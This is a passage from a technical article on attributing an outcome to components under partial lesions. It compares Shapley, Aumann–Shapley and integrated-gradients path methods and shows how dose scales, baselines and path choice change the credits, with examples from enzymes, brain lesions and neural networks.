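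| Very small | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 2.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

For a very small lesion, the ratio for enzyme 3 is seven times the ratio for enzyme 1. For a 90% lesion, it is less than twice as large, and at full removal all three enzymes have the same ratio. Stitt likewise argues that, in experiments, a large decrease in an enzyme can show that a pathway needs it but not how much control it has. He adds that investigators usually have to remove 20–30% or more to get reliable data. In this model, a lesion of that size would overstate the coefficients but still rank the enzymes correctly.

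Stitt's own example is Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. He and his colleagues grew tobacco plants with about 35–40%, 60% and 90% less of it than normal. The smallest reduction lowered photosynthesis by only about 7%, which they converted into a control coefficient of about 0.15. Each remaining enzyme molecule captured more carbon dioxide on average, mainly because the plant kept a larger fraction of them active. Photosynthesis fell steeply once more than half of the Rubisco was gone. If photosynthesis had fallen in a straight line to zero as Rubisco was removed, the first reduction would have lowered it by 35–40%.

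This coefficient may not equal Rubisco's Aumann–Shapley share. The plants grew in slightly limiting light, so doubling all their enzymes would probably not have doubled photosynthesis. To find the share, one would have to lower all the components together and measure Rubisco's effect at each level.

The resistance formula also has limits as a model. According to *Optimal enzyme profiles in unbranched metabolic pathways*, the first reaction usually has all the control when the reactions cannot run backwards. The flux then equals the rate of the first step as long as the later enzymes have enough capacity, as in J = min(e1, 2·e2, 2·e3). Enzyme 1 limits the flux along the whole straight path, so it gets all the Aumann–Shapley credit, but each enzyme's Shapley value is still 1/3. An engineer who wants more product should start with enzyme 1, while a drug designer who can block an enzyme completely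 could choose any of the three.

Sundararajan and Najmi discuss a similar function, the minimum of two variables, where one rises from 0 to 5 and the other from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller variable, which they consider reasonable if that variable is seen as the critical one. They report Shapley credits of 2.5 for the larger variable and −1.5 for the smaller, and explain that the smaller one's credit is negative because it pulls the minimum down. But their own definition of the Shapley value gives each variable 1/2, because the minimum is zero whenever either variable is zero.

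### Spare capacity

Many components can lose some of their strength without any effect on the outcome. *Intelligent host engineering for metabolic flux optimisation in biotechnology* describes the typical curve of flux against the amount of one enzyme as steep at low levels and nearly flat at high ones. An extreme version is

F = min(1, t1 + 2·t2)

where two components supply the same thing, component 2 has twice the capacity of component 1, and the system needs one unit. Either component alone is sufficient, so the corner values are those of the backup pair and the Shapley value is 1/2 each.

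On the straight path, the supply is 3s and reaches the required unit at s = 1/3. The derivatives are 1 and 2 up to that point, and both are zero beyond it because the outcome is saturated. The credits are therefore 1/3 and 2/3. All of the credit comes from the lowest third of the path, where both components are badly damaged.

In the intact system, lesioning a single component has no effect, even if the component is removed completely. If the threat is the sudden loss of one component, the even split is appropriate because each is an equally good backup for the other. If a disease weakens both components together, the unequal split is more useful. With both at 20% of full strength, the outcome is 0.6. Restoring component 1 to 30% raises the outcome to 0.7, and restoring component 2 to 30% instead raises it to 0.8.

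The multilinear extension provides a simple check for systems like these. An investigator who has measured the corners can calculate L with every component at one half and compare it with the actual outcome when every component is at half strength. The table gives both numbers as a share of the intact outcome.

| System | Each component at half strength | Each component intact half of the time |
|---|---|---|
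| Backup pair, t1 + t2 − t1·t2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| t1·t2² | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Three enzymes in a chain | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Spare capacity, min(1, t1 + 2·t2) | 1 | 3/4 |

A mismatch shows that multilinear interpolation from the corners does not predict the interior, so graded lesions might change the credits, but they need not. For example, at t1 = t2 = 1/2 the function t1²·t2² equals 1/16, while interpolation gives 1/4, yet the Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values both give the two components equal shares.

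### Thresholds

Some components work normally until they fall below a critical level and then fail completely. Suppose F is 1 if t1 is at least 0.3 and t2 is at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. F is constant except where it jumps, so its derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Integrated gradients would therefore give both components zero credit, although F rises from 0 to 1.

The game among pieces can still be used here. With small pieces, the outcome jumps near s = 0.6, when a piece of component 2 returns. In the limit, component 2 gets all the credit because its threshold is crossed last. If either component were enough on its own, component 1 would get all the credit because its threshold is crossed first. With full removal, each component's Shapley value is 1/2 in both systems. Mertens's extension of the theory, which also handles kinks, covers games with jumps, including majority games.

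Giving all the credit to component 2 shows only that its failure stops the system when both components wear down at the same rate. The credit would be the same if component 1 had a threshold of 0.59, but it would move entirely to component 1 if that threshold were 0.61. The thresholds themselves, 0.3 and 0.6, are more informative than either set of credits.

A general method for jumps came from consumer lending, where lenders have to explain the scores their models give applicants. Those models often include decision trees, whose output jumps when a variable passes a cut-off. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) replaces a jump with a steep ramp, calculates the integral, and takes the limit as the ramp gets steeper. For a single cut-off on one variable, that variable gets the whole jump, whichever path crosses the cut-off.

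The algorithm of Merrill and colleagues follows the straight path and finds every point where it meets a cut-off. Between these points, it integrates the gradient as usual. At each one, it credits the jump to the variable that has reached its cut-off. If several variables reach theirs at the same point, the algorithm evaluates the model in each of the cells that meet there and divides the jump using the Shapley weights. With both cut-offs at 0.5, each variable would thus get 1/2. A jump exactly at the start or end of the path follows a separate rule, which they derive from the requirement that reversing the path reverses the sign of every credit.

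Suppose component 1 works in proportion to its level, but only if component 2 is at 0.2 or above. On the straight path, the outcome is zero until s = 0.2, when it jumps to 0.2. Generalized Integrated Gradients credits that jump to component 2. The outcome then rises smoothly to 1 as component 1 recovers, and component 1 gets the remaining 0.8. Ordinary integrated gradients also gives 0.8 to component 1 but gives nothing to component 2, so its credits add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The Shapley value is again 1/2 each. Component 2 gets only 0.2 under Generalized Integrated Gradients because it can lose 80% of its strength without affecting the outcome, although losing all of it would reduce the outcome to zero.

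Merrill and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies their axioms, and they call its credits objective, unlike Shapley credits, which depend on how one represents a missing variable. The proof supports this claim less than it seems to, because one axiom lets the credits depend only on the function's values near the path. That axiom excludes the binary Shapley value, since most corners of the cube are far from the straight path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, and that applies here.

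Feng and colleagues also criticize the method, saying that it simply uses Shapley values at the jumps. They recommend the Shapley value for models built from trees. Merrill and colleagues accept that the two methods are closely related but say theirs takes less computation. The Shapley calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model, whereas theirs grows exponentially only with the number that reach a cut-off at the same point. In their studies, at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one variable.

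The uniqueness proof requires each cut-off to depend on a single variable, which suits decision trees better than biology. A system might fail when the combined strength of two components drops too low, for example if F is 1 when t1 + 2·t2 is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. The proof does not cover this case, but the game among pieces still assigns credit. A piece of component 2 adds twice as much to the total as a piece of component 1, so in a random order it is twice as likely to take the total past the threshold. In the limit, the credits are 1/3 and 2/3, the same as in the spare-capacity example.

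## What half a lesion means

A response function such as F = t1·t2² takes the participation levels t1 and t2 as given. An experimenter has to produce them, and can "half lesion" the same component in several ways.

### Five ways to lesion a component partly

Let a be the component's normal activity on the current input, such as the output of an attention head or the firing rate of a group of neurons.

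| Procedure | Level 1 | Level 0.5 | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale the output, t·a | Normal output | Half the normal output | No output |
| Blend the output with a substitute b, t·a + (1 − t)·b | Normal output | Midpoint between a and b | b alone |
| Add noise | No noise | Half of the information gets through | Output unrelated to the input |
| Remove at random | Works on every trial | Works fully on half of the trials | Never works |
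| Destroy sub-units or tissue | Nothing destroyed | Half destroyed | Everything destroyed |

Scaling is the simplest procedure in an artificial network because it takes one multiplication. Gong and colleagues used it to scale down attention heads in steps of a quarter. However, zero may be far from the component's normal output. If a unit's activity ranges from 8 to 12, both halving it and setting it to zero produce values that the rest of the network never received in training. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set weights to zero but warn that this does not truly remove a component, because it shifts the network's activity out of its usual range. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unusual input that later components receive.

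Blending avoids this by moving the component toward a more plausible value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the common substitutes for a component's activity, including its average over a set of inputs and its value on a different input. The average carries no information about the current input, but it may be a value that never occurs, as when a unit that is always at 0 or 10 has an average of 5.

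Replacing a component's activity with its value on another input has a different weakness, because a full lesion can mislead the network as well as remove information. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked language models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. They then moved the activity of selected neurons from its value on one statement toward its value on the other. Halfway, such a neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, so a half lesion is enough to remove its information. At level 0, the full lesion, the neuron signals the wrong answer.

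Ahmad and colleagues also place the usual full ablations on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activity is 4 on the true statement of a pair and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement takes it past the false value, to a participation level of −1. On the false statement, setting it to zero moves it further from the true value, to a level of 2, so the ablation strengthens the neuron's signal. Replacing the activity with the average, say 3, is a half lesion for this pair. But for a pair with activities of 3.6 and 3.4, the same average gives a level of −2 on the true statement. So the level varies from pair to pair, and the experimenter does not choose it.

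Noise reduces how much the component's output reveals about its input. The informational lesioning method, developed for simulated agents, treats a lesion as a noisy channel in this way. Take a component that is either on or off, equally often, and flip its state with probability p on each trial. The information that gets through, in bits per trial, is

I(p) = 1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

If noise flips a binary component's state with probability p, the information the component can transmit falls from 1 bit at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1/2, where the output is a coin toss. Flipping the state on 11% of trials halves the information, and flipping it on 25%, midway between no noise and a coin toss, leaves only 19%. The main weakness of this method is that noise adds activity as well as removing information. A neuron that normally fires on 1% of trials would fire on half of them if a coin toss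 replaced it. The outcome also varies between runs, so the investigator has to average over many.

Random removal, the multilinear case, keeps a component with probability t on each trial and otherwise removes it completely, so it doesn't measure the effect of weakening a component. The scores also depend on t. Shah and colleagues ablate a random 10% of the 2,306 filters (small pattern detectors) in one image classifier, repeat this with 50,000 random sets, and fit a score to each filter. With so few filters missing, a filter's backup is usually present. If each filter were missing independently with probability 0.1, each member of a backup pair would score about 0.1 on an outcome of 1, compared with a Shapley value of 1/2.

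Destroying sub-units is the natural way to make a partial lesion in a brain, and it is easy to imitate in models. *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles* describes a model of economic choice in which the researchers silenced a random 10–75% of the units in a layer. In every layer, lesions of 25% did less damage than lesions of 50% or 75%. However, the percentage doesn't specify which units are lost. *Recovery from disorders of consciousness* uses a network with 116 excitatory and 28 inhibitory neurons in its main layer and lesions the two types separately and together. Losing 14 inhibitory neurons removes half of that type but only about a tenth of the layer.

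The same ambiguity affects real tissue. In *Laser-Induced Apoptosis of Corticothalamic Neurons in Layer VI of Auditory Cortex*, researchers killed neurons that connect the cortex to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The layer lost about 40% of all its neurons, which corresponded to about 80% of these connecting neurons. Its participation level was therefore about 0.6 if all neurons are counted and about 0.2 if only the connecting neurons are.

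### The credits depend on the scale

Suppose component 2 of the running example is a group of cells in which every pair shares a connection. One team measures t2, the fraction of cells that survive, and writes the system as F = t1·t2². A second team measures u, the fraction of connections that survive. If half the cells die, only about a quarter of the connections remain, so u = t2², and the second team writes the same system as F = t1·u. Both measures are 0 when the component is gone and 1 when it is intact.

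On the first scale, the Aumann–Shapley credits are 1/3 and 2/3. On the second, both derivatives equal s on the straight path, so the credits are 1/2 and 1/2. The system and its two end states are the same on both scales, and the binary Shapley value is 1/2 for each component on both.

The credits differ because the two teams disagree about which states count as halfway. When the second team sets both dials to 0.5, about 71% of the cells in component 2 are alive, compared with 50% for the first team. On the second scale, component 1 therefore recovers while component 2 is more intact, so its marginal contributions are larger. If a team measures component 2 by u = t2^p, component 1 gets a credit of p/(p + 2). That is 0.2 for p = 1/2 and 0.8 for p = 8, and a suitable scale can give component 1 any credit between 0 and 1.

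The problem also arises for small lesions. Near the intact state, the outcome is twice as sensitive to t2 as to t1, but equally sensitive to u and t1.

A linear change of units does not change the attribution because the halfway state stays the same. If the first team reports percentages instead of fractions, the effect per unit becomes 100 times smaller and the range becomes 100 times larger, so their product is the same. Sun and Sundararajan call this property affine scale invariance. It also covers shifts of the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, provided the starting state remains the same physical state, so 0 °C becomes 32 °F.

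This condition is easy to violate. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests whether adding a constant to a network's inputs, in a way that leaves its behaviour unchanged, changes the attributions. Whether integrated gradients gives the same attributions depends on the reference point and the type of shift. For instance, a reference fixed at zero represents a different image once the inputs have shifted.

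Cost sharing has the same difficulty. *Ordinal proportional cost sharing* (Wang and Zhu, 2002) gives an example involving the cost of travelling to a destination from two places, A and B. With the distances as variables, the cost is t1 + √t2 + t1·√t2, and the Aumann–Shapley shares at (1, 1) are 5/3 for A and 4/3 for B. If travel time replaces distance, the cost becomes t1 + t2 + t1·t2, and both shares are 3/2.

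Transforming every component's scale in the same way does not change the credits. For example, if both components of t1·t2² are measured by the squares of their surviving fractions, equal readings still mean equal fractions, and the credits stay at 1/3 and 2/3. The method therefore requires a justified claim about which states of different components are equally lesioned, but not a correct absolute scale for each component. Such a claim is hard to make when one component is an enzyme and another is a membrane.

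### The baseline

The binary Shapley value also depends on the baseline, the state at level 0. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value and which positions in the text to ablate.

In the running example, a system's outcome is x1·x2², where x1 and x2 are the activities of two components, both normally 1, and lesions scale both activities toward zero. If the investigator instead lesions component 2 by moving it toward its average activity, 0.5, its activity at level t2 is 0.5 + 0.5·t2, and the outcome becomes t1·(0.5 + 0.5·t2)². The table gives the credits for each combination of baselines.

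| Baseline of component 1 | Baseline of component 2 | Aumann–Shapley credits | Binary Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.63, 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29, 0.58 | 0.31, 0.56 |

Component 2 is more important than component 1 in the first row but less important in the second. Its lesion removes less when half of its activity remains at the baseline, so it receives less credit. In the last row, the credits add up to 0.875 because the outcome is still 0.125 when both components are at their baselines.

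The baseline matters for real networks too. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with whichever constant value harms the network's performance least. On common language tasks, zero, average or resampled values typically increased the loss far more than the best constant did, so most of the damage measured with them came from the substitute value rather than the missing information. However, the best constant depends on the task and has to be found by optimisation.

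Some researchers average over many baselines drawn from data. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) discuss a sum x1 + x2 in which each variable is either 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 is 2 in 10%, then on the input (2, 2) x1 gets a credit of 0.1 and x2 gets 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry, because the function treats the two variables alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average explains more of the deviation from the average outcome. The two positions are consistent because they concern different questions. For lesions, averaging makes a component's credit depend partly on how unusual its activity is on the given input.

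Janzing and colleagues also warn against drawing substitutes that depend on the values of the other variables. Suppose the outcome is x1 and x2 always equals x1, with both equally likely to be 0 or 1. Keeping x2 = 1 and filling in a matching x1 gives an outcome of 1, so x2 gets a Shapley credit of 1/4 on the input (1, 1), although it has no effect on the outcome. If the substitute for x1 is drawn independently of x2, the credit of x2 is 0. An investigator who fills in a lesioned component's activity from its neighbours' activity risks the same error.

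### Possible remedies

A physical dose is the most direct way to fix the scale. Enzyme concentration and the number of surviving cells can be measured independently of the outcome, so nobody can adjust them to get a preferred answer. The investigator must still decide which physical quantity to use. The auditory cortex study could have used either 0.6 or 0.2, and in Stitt's tobacco plants the amount of Rubisco and its activity fell by different proportions. The choice is easiest to defend when a single process, such as a disease or a drug, weakens every component and the question is about that process. Component states that occur at the same stage of the process can then count as equal lesions.

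Transmitted information offers a common unit for components that share no physical quantity, but the credits still depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a system reports whether two on/off signals match, and a separate component carries each signal. The system's score is 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than chance. If the investigator flips the signals independently with probabilities p1 and p2, the score is (1 − 2·p1)·(1 − 2·p2). With 1 − 2p as the participation level of both components, each gets a credit of 1/2. If the level of component 2 is instead the information it transmits, component 1 gets 0.72 and component 2 gets 0.28. Putting both on the information scale restores the even split, because both levels then depend on the flip probabilities in the same way.

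The information scale also depends on the inputs used to measure it, and it includes information that the rest of the system may never use. Without noise, a component with continuous activity has no upper limit on the information it can transmit, so "half the information" has no meaning until the investigator chooses a noise level for the intact component.

Publishing the whole dose-response curve lets readers choose their own scale for the horizontal axis and recalculate. Ahmad and colleagues report effects at eight doses, from the intact activity to four times the full swap. Between the intact activity and the full swap, the contributions of most of the later units they tested changed in nearly a straight line. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the units' contributions at the intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's response range. Beyond the full swap, the responses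 levelled off. The study covered one true-or-false task in four models, but it suggests that a few doses within the natural range can describe a curve well.

Separate curves for each component are not enough to calculate credits. In both t1·t2² and min(t1, t2²), lowering one component while the other stays intact gives the curves t1 and t2². The two functions also agree whenever each component is either fully intact or fully lesioned. Yet the Aumann–Shapley credits are (1/3, 2/3) for the product and (0, 1) for the minimum, because in the minimum component 2 alone limits the outcome along the whole straight path. Readers who want to change the scale therefore need outcomes for combinations of partial lesions. Ten levels for each of eight brain regions would make 100 million combinations, so in practice an investigator can publish the full surface for only a few components.

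Using only the corners, where each component is either intact or fully ablated, makes the scale irrelevant. Sprumont (1998), in *Ordinal cost sharing*, calls this kind of independence ordinality, which requires the shares to stay the same under essentially any increasing change of the measuring scales. He uses it to characterise the Shapley–Shubik rule, as the binary Shapley value is called in cost sharing. Using only the corners is a sound choice for an artificial network, where full ablation is easy, if the investigator cares about whole components.

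With natural lesions, choosing a scale becomes choosing a cut-off for how much damage makes a region "lesioned". When Zavaglia and colleagues used a cut-off of 50%, they found only four distinct lesion patterns among patients with left-sided strokes and six among those with right-sided strokes. Using each region's median damage as its cut-off gave 37 and 40. They also trained the model that predicts missing scores using the original damage percentages, and compared the resulting Shapley values with those from the binary data. With one type of model, the two rankings of brain regions were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of −0.21 and −0.05 for the two hemispheres. With a more flexible model, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.46. The scores at the corners in such a study are predictions, and the credits depend on how the investigator makes them.

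*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* includes a method that, for each region, correlates patients' damage ranks with their performance ranks. Ranks stay the same under any increasing change of scale, so this method keeps some of the graded information without depending on the units. However, it considers one region at a time, and its results do not add up to the total loss.

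No simple repair of the Aumann–Shapley value removes its dependence on scale. When the outcome depends only on the total amount of tissue, the value credits each patch in proportion to its size. Wang and Zhu report that this property conflicts with ordinality (independence from scale) for any method that gives irrelevant components no credit and whose credits add across outcomes. Their method keeps both properties, but its credits do not add across outcomes. It rescales each component nonlinearly so that all components have the same constant marginal effect along the straight path, then divides the outcome in proportion to the rescaled amounts.

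The proof that this gives a unique answer requires every marginal effect to stay above a positive minimum. Lesion studies often violate that condition, because a component has no effect while another essential one is missing. For t1·t2², any split of the credit passes the test. If component 1 follows t1 = s^c and component 2 follows t2² = s^(1 − c), their credits grow at the constant rates c and 1 − c, for any c between 0 and 1.

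## How the choice of path changes the attribution

Wang and Zhu's method uses a curved path from the fully lesioned system to the intact one. Changing a component's dose scale has the same effect, since a path that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Both belong to a larger family of methods that allow paths of almost any shape.

### Path methods

Let γ(s) = (γ₁(s), ..., γₙ(s)) be the participation levels at stage s of the recovery, with every level at 0 when s = 0 and at 1 when s = 1. The credit of component i along this path is

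aᵢ = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂tᵢ (γ(s)) · γᵢ′(s) ds

The first factor is the outcome's response to a slight change in component i at the current state. The second is the rate at which component i is recovering at that state. Sundararajan and colleagues call any attribution of this form a path method, and they consider paths on which no component moves backwards. On the straight path every rate is 1, and the formula gives the Aumann–Shapley value.

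In a lesion study, a path is a sequence of joint states of damage. It specifies, for example, how badly component 2 is lesioned when component 1 is at half strength. Each component's credit is the sum of its marginal effects at the states on the path only. The speed of travel along the path doesn't change the credits.

The chain-rule argument for completeness on the straight path also works on every other path, so the credits always add up to F(1, ..., 1) − F(0, ..., 0). This means that checking their sum cannot show whether the path was badly chosen.

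Take F = t1·t2² along the curve t1 = s^p, t2 = s^q, where p and q are positive and the component with the larger exponent lags behind the other. For component 1, the integrand is s^(2q) · p·s^(p−1). For component 2, it is 2·s^(p+q) · q·s^(q−1). Integrating gives

credit of component 1 = p/(p + 2q)

credit of component 2 = 2q/(p + 2q)

The table shows three such curves, along with the two paths that restore one component completely before starting on the other.

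| Path | Level of component 1 when component 2 is at half strength | Credit of component 1 | Credit of component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 first, then component 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| t1 = s, t2 = s² | 0.71 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| t1 = s, t2 = s (straight) | 0.50 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| t1 = s², t2 = s | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Component 2 first, then component 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The marginal effect of component 1 is t2², so component 1 gets a larger attribution if it recovers when component 2 is already strong. In a backup pair, a component that lags gets a smaller attribution, because it adds little if its backup is already working. For F = t1 + t2 − t1·t2 on the same curves, component 1 gets q/(p + q), which is 2/3 when it leads with (p, q) = (1, 2) and 1/3 when it lags with (2, 1).

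The path also matters in the chain of three enzymes with resistances of 1, 2 and 7. On the straight path, enzyme 1 gets 10% of the credit and enzyme 3 gets 70%. If enzyme 1 lags, with its level equal to the square of the others' level, its share rises to 35% and enzyme 3's falls to 51%. This happens because enzyme 1, while it is scarce, limits the flux more than its resistance in the intact pathway would suggest.

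### Paths along the edges of the cube

The first and last rows of the table are edge paths, which restore one component at a time. On each edge, the integral gives the restored component the whole change in F, which is its marginal contribution in that order of restoration. The binary Shapley value is therefore the average of n! path integrals, one for each order. In the table, the two edge paths average to an even split, which the curve t1 = s², t2 = s matches only by coincidence.

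*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) compares the binary Shapley value with the Aumann–Shapley value by the paths they use. It also describes the serial path from cost sharing, on which all components grow at the same absolute rate, each stopping when it is complete. Two patches of tissue that regrow the same number of cells per day would follow this path.

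In the earlier example, the patches have sizes 5 and 1, and the outcome is the cube of the total tissue. On the serial path, both patches first grow from 0 to 1, which raises the outcome from 0 to 8 and gives each patch 4. The large patch then grows alone from 1 to 5 and gets the remaining 208. The large patch ends with 212 and the small one with 4, compared with 180 and 36 on the straight path and 170 and 46 under the binary Shapley value.

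Ward and colleagues point out that averaging the credits from any path and its mirror images treats all components alike, so there are infinitely many symmetric methods. For example, averaging the credits from the curves (s², s) and (s, s²) for t1·t2² gives 0.35 to component 1 and 0.65 to component 2.

### When the path makes no difference

For a smooth F, every path gives the same credits exactly when no two components interact, meaning that ∂²F/∂tᵢ∂tⱼ = 0 at every point in the cube for every pair i ≠ j.

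If all the mixed derivatives are zero, then ∂F/∂tᵢ depends on tᵢ alone, so the credit of component i is the integral of a function of tᵢ from 0 to 1, which is the same on every path. Ward and colleagues derive this half of the result for up to three components from Stokes's theorem, which relates an integral around a loop to an integral over the surface inside it.

For the other half, suppose that the mixed derivative for components i and j is positive at some point. Since F is smooth, it is also positive throughout a small square around that point, with tᵢ between a and a + h, tⱼ between b and b + h, and every other level fixed. Draw two paths that go from the fully lesioned state to the lower corner of the square, cross to the opposite corner, and continue to the intact state. They differ only inside the square, where one path raises i before j and the other raises j before i. Writing only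 the levels of i and j, the credit of component i is larger on the second path by

[F(a + h, b + h) − F(a, b + h)] − [F(a + h, b) − F(a, b)]

The difference between a component's credits under the two paths equals the integral of the mixed derivative over the square. If the mixed derivative is positive or negative throughout the square, the integral has the same sign, so the two credits differ.

With two components, the argument extends to any two paths that do not cross. Component 1 gets more on the path where component 2 is further ahead, by the integral of the mixed derivative over the area between the paths. For t1·t2², the mixed derivative is 2·t2, which integrates to 1/3 over the triangle where component 1 is ahead and 2/3 over the triangle where component 2 is ahead. The straight path separates the triangles, so component 1 gets 1/3 more on the straight path than on the edge path where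 it returns first, and 2/3 less than on the edge path where it returns last.

The straight path therefore matches the binary Shapley value if the interaction is equally strong on both sides of it, as when the mixed derivative is constant (for example, in t1·t2). Ward and colleagues extend the result to any number of components when F is a sum of one-component terms and products of two components. They pair each edge path with the one that restores the components in reverse order, and the two deviations from the straight path cancel. Their result is a special case of Sun and Sundararajan's theorem. Other paths can still give different attributions for such functions. For example, on the curve t1 = s², t2 = s, component 1 of t1·t2 gets 2/3 instead of 1/2.

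If every mixed derivative is zero or positive and no path moves backwards, full-lesion measurements limit the credit a component can get. It gets the least when it returns first and the most when it returns last. For F = t1 + t2 + 0.2·t1·t2, these limits are 1 and 1.2 for either component. For the enzyme chain, they are 0% and 100%, so they don't narrow the range. If every mixed derivative is zero or negative, the limits are reversed.

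Full lesions cannot show that a path is irrelevant, however. The function

F = t1 + t2 + 16·t1·(1 − t1)·t2·(1 − t2)

is perfectly additive at the corners, where the last term vanishes. The straight path gives each component 1, but the curve t1 = s², t2 = s gives them 1.53 and 0.47. An investigator who suspects such an interaction has to lesion two components partly and at the same time.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

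Most research on alternative paths concerns image classifiers. The components are pixels, the baseline is usually a black image, and the straight path brightens the image uniformly. The resulting maps often assign attribution to background pixels unrelated to the object.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace part of this noise to the path. In one of their examples, the network's score barely changes after the first 30% of the straight path, but the derivatives with respect to individual pixels remain large. The pixels' effects on the score cancel one another at each step, so completeness holds. But one pixel's effects at different steps need not cancel, and irrelevant pixels end up with credit.

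Their remedy is to choose the path while moving along it. At each step, the algorithm computes the derivative for every pixel that has not yet reached its final value. It moves the 10% of pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives toward their final values, then repeats, so the most sensitive pixels move last. The aim is to keep the sum of the absolute contributions low. Finding the best path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so the algorithm instead makes the best choice at each step.

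Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well the credits separated an object's pixels, as marked by people, from the rest of the image. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a standard collection of photographs, the guided path raised the scores of three networks from 0.63–0.67 to about 0.71. On retina photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector that ignores the network. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 evenly spaced points, called anchors, raised the retina score to 0.863.

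They also tested closed loops, in which a path runs from an image through two others and back to the start. They take the correct credit for every pixel to be zero. Over 10,000 loops, the guided method's error was about four to five times smaller than the straight path's. But a loop's credits equal the interaction it encloses, so a path method can correctly return non-zero credits when pixels interact. The test shows that the guided path picks up less interaction, but not that its credits are more accurate.

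The method can give no credit to a component that the system needs. For t1·t2², the system fails without component 1, yet the credits are 0 and 1. Both derivatives are zero at the start, so both components begin to move. From then on, the derivative for component 1, t2², is smaller than the derivative for component 2, 2·t1·t2, so component 1 rises to full strength before component 2 continues. For t1·t2, the derivatives stay equal and each component gets 1/2, but raising the exponent on t2 to 1.01 would shift all the credit to component 2. With 20 anchors, the credits for t1·t2² are 0.31 and 0.69, close to those on the straight path.

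By the same formulas, credits no longer add across outcomes. For t1·t2 + t1·t2², component 1 again rises first, so the credits are 0 and 2. Computing the credits for each term separately and adding them gives 1/2 and 3/2. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity as a question for further study, and this example shows that it fails. They show that completeness and symmetry still hold and that irrelevant components still get no credit.

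### IG²

In *IG²*, Zhuo and Ge (2024) change both the path and the baseline. They pick a reference image from another class, then alter the image to be explained in small steps so that the activity in the network's second-to-last layer becomes more like the activity the reference produces. The final altered image is the baseline, and the path runs from it back through the earlier altered images to the original. This addresses the problem of saturation, because the path quickly leaves the region around the original image where the output is saturated. It also lets black pixels get credit, which is impossible on the straight path from a black baseline.

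Their toy example is y = max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3, 3). The straight path from (0, 0) gives x1 all the credit, because x2 − 1 is always the smaller of the two. Their method finds the baseline (0, 1) and gives x2 some credit. This difference comes from the path, because a straight line from (0, 1) would still give x2 nothing. Some credit for x2 is reasonable, since it would keep the output at 2 if x1 were removed. The binary Shapley value measured from (0, 0) gives 2 to x1 and 1 to x2.

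On photographs, IG² scored 0.805 on a test against human annotations, compared with 0.599 for the guided path and 0.536 for the straight path from a black image. Straight paths from other images in the data scored 0.666, so part of the gain comes from better baselines. Zhuo and Ge report that an ablation study supports the new path and the new baseline separately. The gain almost disappeared in classifying questions by type, where IG² scored 0.942 and the straight path 0.937 on a measure of the network's confidence as words were restored in order of credit.

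The method gives each image its own baseline, so the total to be divided depends on the search, and credits from two images describe departures from different states. The path can also leave the region between the baseline and the image, which would correspond to participation levels below 0 or above 1. Since the search uses a hidden layer, two networks with identical outputs can get different credits. Zhuo and Ge claim that identical credits are guaranteed only if the hidden layers also match. Like the guided path, this one depends on the function, so credits are not guaranteed to add across outcomes.

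### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, build the path from the image alone. They treat the difference between the image and the baseline as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns, each with a strength. Strong patterns usually capture broad shapes, and weak ones capture fine texture and noise. The path adds the strong patterns first, because image networks are sensitive to fine detail and may respond erratically if it is added before the shapes.

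An overlap setting ω controls how strictly the patterns appear one after another. A pattern whose strength is a fraction r of the strongest begins to appear at s = (1 − ω)·(1 − r) and is complete ω later. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4, so a pattern with half the maximum strength rises from s = 0.3 to s = 0.7. At ω = 1, all patterns rise together and the path is straight.

One study compared ten attribution methods by restoring pixels in order of credit, then deleting them in the same order. Each method's score is the network's confidence during restoration minus its confidence during deletion, so higher is better. The table shows some of the results for two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. Blur Integrated Gradients starts with a blurred image and sharpens it. Enhanced and Manifold Integrated Gradients use a second network, trained to generate images, to keep the path close to realistic pictures.

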